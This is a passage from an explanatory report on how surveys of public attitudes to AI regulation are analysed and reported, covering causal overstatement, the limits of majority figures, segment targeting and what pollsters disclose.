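| Cause | Views of the EU's rules are "a key driver of willingness to endorse legal constraints" | One telephone survey | In Germany in 2023, 93% of people who thought the EU's proposed rules not strict enough wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 73% of those who thought them too strict. |
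| Cause | "Behaviour drives trust" | 115 people asked once | Among 115 respondents, those who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. |

The "key driver" sentence may even reverse cause and effect, since people who already want tough laws may call the EU's rules too weak for that reason.

The corrections all specify who answered and what they said. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* recommends the same style. It contrasts the finding that, among 80 undergraduates, heavier users of social media "reported slightly higher anxiety scores" with the claim that social media "causes increased anxiety".

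### "Driver", "shapes" and "impact"

Making people the subject of the sentence removes many accidental causal claims. For example, "concern shapes support for regulation" can become "people who were concerned about AI were more likely to support regulation", which describes two groups without presenting concern as a cause. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, note that even the word "lower" can be descriptive, as in "people with X had lower Y", or causal, as in "X lowered Y".

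Haber and colleagues also asked 47 reviewers, most of them trained researchers, to rate how causal various words sound. "Impact", "effect" and "affect" generally scored higher than "associate" and "correlate", but the reviewers came close to agreeing only on "cause". More than half thought that even "associate" implied some causation. *Watch your language*, which examines 200 veterinary studies, counts "influences" and "impacts" as causal words but "explain" as non-causal. A minister who reads that fear of AI "explains" 87.7% of the variance in views of the EU's rules may well take the word as causal.

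The word "driver" causes confusion because analysts often use it for any strong predictor, while campaigners take it to mean something worth changing. Medicine has the same problem with "risk factor". *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* found the term in 59 of 66 articles, some of which treated risk factors as targets for intervention.

### How often researchers overstate

Calvin Isch and colleagues used language models to classify 194,631 social science articles that relied on cross-sectional data. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), an average of 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. The 2024 rate ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. The classifier probably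 missed some causal language, but when the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals by hand, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had better grounds for their causal claims.

Gunseor and Bleske-Rechek (2018), in *Does the Language Fit the Evidence?*, reviewed 660 conference posters and 651 journal articles in psychology. Over half of each group used clear causal language, and fewer than half of those described a design or findings that clearly justified it.

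A recommendation can imply causation even when the finding is stated without causal words. Haber and colleagues examined 1,170 health studies without random assignment, and 34% of the abstracts recommended some action. In 44.5% of those, or about 15% of all the abstracts, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the finding did.

Wang and Yu (2026) analysed over 90,000 abstracts of observational studies and found causal language more often in work by less experienced authors and smaller teams. An earlier version, *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), concluded that such language is "not solely driven by the strength of evidence" but also by authors' backgrounds. That conclusion is also a causal claim based on observational data.

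None of these samples consists of studies of AI attitudes, so the rate in such studies may differ. Researchers who draw graphs can avoid the problem. *Unveiling Dietary Complexity* reviewed 18 studies that used network analysis on people's diets, and 17 of them made no strong causal claims.

A disclaimer doesn't reliably stop readers from repeating a causal claim. Isch and colleagues gave 1,105 US adults with degrees one of 28 real abstracts and asked them to summarise what the study showed. Among people who read the original causal wording, 71% wrote a causal summary. Adding a note that the study was cross-sectional lowered this to 64%, a drop that could be due to chance, while rewriting the abstract in associational language lowered it to 50%. The note did make people less likely to agree, when asked directly, that the study provided causal evidence, so they apparently understood the warning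 but still summarised the finding as causal.

Warnings worked better on language models. GPT-4.1 made causal claims in 99% of its summaries of the original abstracts, but in 42% when the abstract came with the note. In another test, of five models, summaries requested in plain language made more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts did, while asking for caution cut the average rate to 5%. Anyone using a chatbot to turn a survey paper into a briefing should therefore ask it to be cautious.

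### The case for stating the causal question

Some researchers think avoiding causal words makes matters worse. If a team wants to know whether distrust of AI raises support for regulation, writing that distrust "predicts" support hides that question. The team doesn't have to defend the assumptions a causal answer requires, but readers draw the causal conclusion anyway.

Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, tested this on 142 people, mostly psychology researchers and doctoral students. Each read two abstracts of invented studies, one written in causal language and one in ambiguous statistical language. They rated the design and analysis 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations higher in the ambiguous version, and thought that version supported the policy advice at least as well as the causal one did.

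Only 55 participants met the criteria the researchers had set in advance, mainly because 79 did not report that exactly one abstract used causal language. Of those 79, 53 thought both did, which suggests that the ambiguous words sounded causal even to specialists.

*Improving causal inference research in general medical journals*, a BMJ editorial by Feeney, Islam and Kurth, supports a proposal that researchers state a causal question openly, report the result as an estimate of a causal effect and list the assumptions behind it. For the invented population of 1,000 in the previous section, a researcher might write, "We estimate that distrusting AI raises support for regulation by 10 points, assuming that distrust of big companies is the only common cause and that views on regulation do not affect trust." A critic could challenge either of these assumptions, but would find none to challenge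 in "Distrust predicts support for regulation."

This is a good argument for a study designed to answer a causal question, but it doesn't justify calling something a driver when the data can't show whether it is a cause or an effect. If the assumptions are too implausible to state in the report, the researchers should describe the two groups and make no recommendations that depend on a causal claim.

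### What a large majority tells a policy-maker

In September 2026, nearly two-thirds of US voters wanted the government to regulate AI, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Harris found 74% support for a regulatory agency, and about 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements for AI in 2023. The questions were worded differently, but all the results were well above half, so a policy-maker can safely say that support for regulation is widespread.

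The majorities don't show which rule people want. A "formal review process" could mean a compulsory government licence or a voluntary check by the company. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters think AI is moving too fast, but those voters might favour anything from a pause to better retraining schemes.

More specific questions reveal how much the answer depends on the rule. For YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), US adult citizens said in April what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. The share opposed to a use ranged from 92%, for generating sexually explicit content of children, to 34%:

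| Use | Should not be allowed (%) | Should be allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making weapons | 76 | 7 |
| Definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 59 | 18 |
| Medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 54 | 27 |
| Personalized legal advice | 45 | 27 |
| Advice on investments and finance | 34 | 39 |

Investment advice is the only one of the 15 uses that more people would allow (39%) than forbid (34%).

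In the same survey, 30% had asked AI for health advice and another 22% would consider it. Forbidding AI tools to give medical information would therefore take away something that about half the public has used or would consider using. YouGov published no question on whether supporters of a ban would accept that loss.

A trade-off question includes what people would have to give up for a policy. In 2025, Gallup asked US adults to choose between safety and speed, and 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That is better evidence of support than a plain yes to regulation, but few people can picture what they would lose if AI developed more slowly. In a more specific survey, researchers would tell each of three random groups that the rules would delay a new medical system by a different amount: a month, a year or five years. If support were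 75%, 70% and 40%, a policy-maker would know roughly how much delay the public would tolerate.

A majority also does not show how much people care about an issue. Suppose that 74% of voters want an AI agency and 26% oppose it, but that only 10% of supporters and 40% of opponents would change their vote over it. Opponents who would change their vote then outnumber supporters who would, by 10.4% of all voters to 7.4%. Rasmussen Reports gives Democrats a significant advantage on AI, but this will win them few votes if hardly anyone ranks AI among their main concerns. A pollster can measure how many people do by asking them to choose their top three issues from a list that includes AI.

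People can support rules for AI while doubting those who would enforce them. Dreksler and colleagues found general support for AI regulation across many surveys, but often only low to middling trust in governments or technology companies to do it well. A government that cites this support as evidence of confidence in its own plans is ignoring the findings on trust.

### Checking advice against a government questionnaire

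Cremaschi and colleagues use the German government's survey to draw lessons for introducing the EU's AI Act, but its questionnaire supports some of those lessons much better than others.

The 90% figure comes from a question about whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and the analysis used two answers, yes and no. It is good evidence that Germans accepted the principle of regulation, but not that they supported the AI Act or any of its provisions.

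Cremaschi and colleagues also write that people who favour regulation "adjust their attitudes based on how adequate current efforts appear". Each person answered only once, so the data cannot show whether anyone's attitudes changed. They also conclude that people become willing to endorse regulation because of how well they think institutions perform, but the EU's rules were still a proposal at the time, so respondents could not have judged how well they worked.

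### Who would respond to a campaign

The same paper suggests that public education may work best when "targeting interest-driven audiences who already engage with technology-related content". Its evidence is that people interested in AI were far more likely to have heard of the EU's rules. One could instead argue for targeting people with no interest in AI, because 93% of them still had something to learn. The survey didn't test a campaign, so it can't show which group would learn more from one.

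Cremaschi and colleagues also compare ten profiles, such as the "Young Informed Left" and the "Disengaged Elder". Each combines age, education, voting intention, interest in AI, how informed people feel and three kinds of exposure to AI. These traits allow 4,608 combinations, three times the number of people interviewed, so many profiles probably match few or no respondents. The network's predictions for those profiles depend on the assumption that links found among other respondents also hold for them. The predictions may be reasonable, but a campaigner who targets such a profile is relying mainly on the model.

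To show that a segment is responsive, researchers have to give a message to a random half of each segment and compare its effects across segments. The result is hard to predict from past experiments. People sceptical of AI responded favourably to positive expert comments in one study, while communitarians who read balanced information about nanotechnology became less favourable towards it.

Comparing a message's effects on different segments takes a large sample. Suppose a message raises support by 8 points in one segment and 2 points in another. With 1,000 people, split equally between the two segments and with half of each segment shown the message, the margin of error on that 6-point difference is about 12 points. Detecting a 6-point difference four times out of five would take about 8,700 people.

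Testing many segments also makes false positives more likely. If a message works equally well on everyone, and researchers compare ten separate segments with the average, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will differ significantly at the 5% level. They should therefore confirm any promising result on new people before a campaign spends money on that segment.

### What to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, expects researchers to publish the details that a reader needs to judge a survey. In short, these are:

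- who paid for the survey and who conducted it
- the exact questions and answer options
- the population, the source of the sample and the method of recruitment
- the dates and the mode of interview
- the number of respondents and the precision of the results, including the design effect
- the weighting method and the source of its targets
- the checks on data quality
- the limitations

YouGov's methods note for its April survey covers most of this list. YouGov reports that 1,082 people from an opt-in panel answered online between 1 and 5 April, and that the published results omit 58 other questions. It also lists the traits used for weighting and gives the range of the weights, from 0.052 to 6.076, so one respondent can count about 117 times as much as another. It doesn't describe any checks for careless answers.

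The weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.848. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.72 and an effective sample size of about 630, which yields the published margin of error of 3.9 points. But YouGov asked each respondent about only ten of the 15 uses of AI, so about 720 people judged each use. The margin for those results, including the five in the table above, is nearer 4.8 points.

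A dependency graph or other model needs further items. Cremaschi and colleagues supply some of them:

| Item | In the German study |
|---|---|
| Weights, and where they enter | No mention |
| Number of people in the model, and effective sample size | Only the 1,506 people interviewed, before the removal of incomplete answers |
| Rule for adding edges | AIC |
| Edge stability | 2,000 resampled datasets, but no frequency for each edge |
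| Imposed arrows | A description of the banned directions |

Publishing the frequencies would take one extra table. Without it, a policy-maker can't tell an edge that appeared in nearly all the resampled datasets from one that barely passed the threshold.
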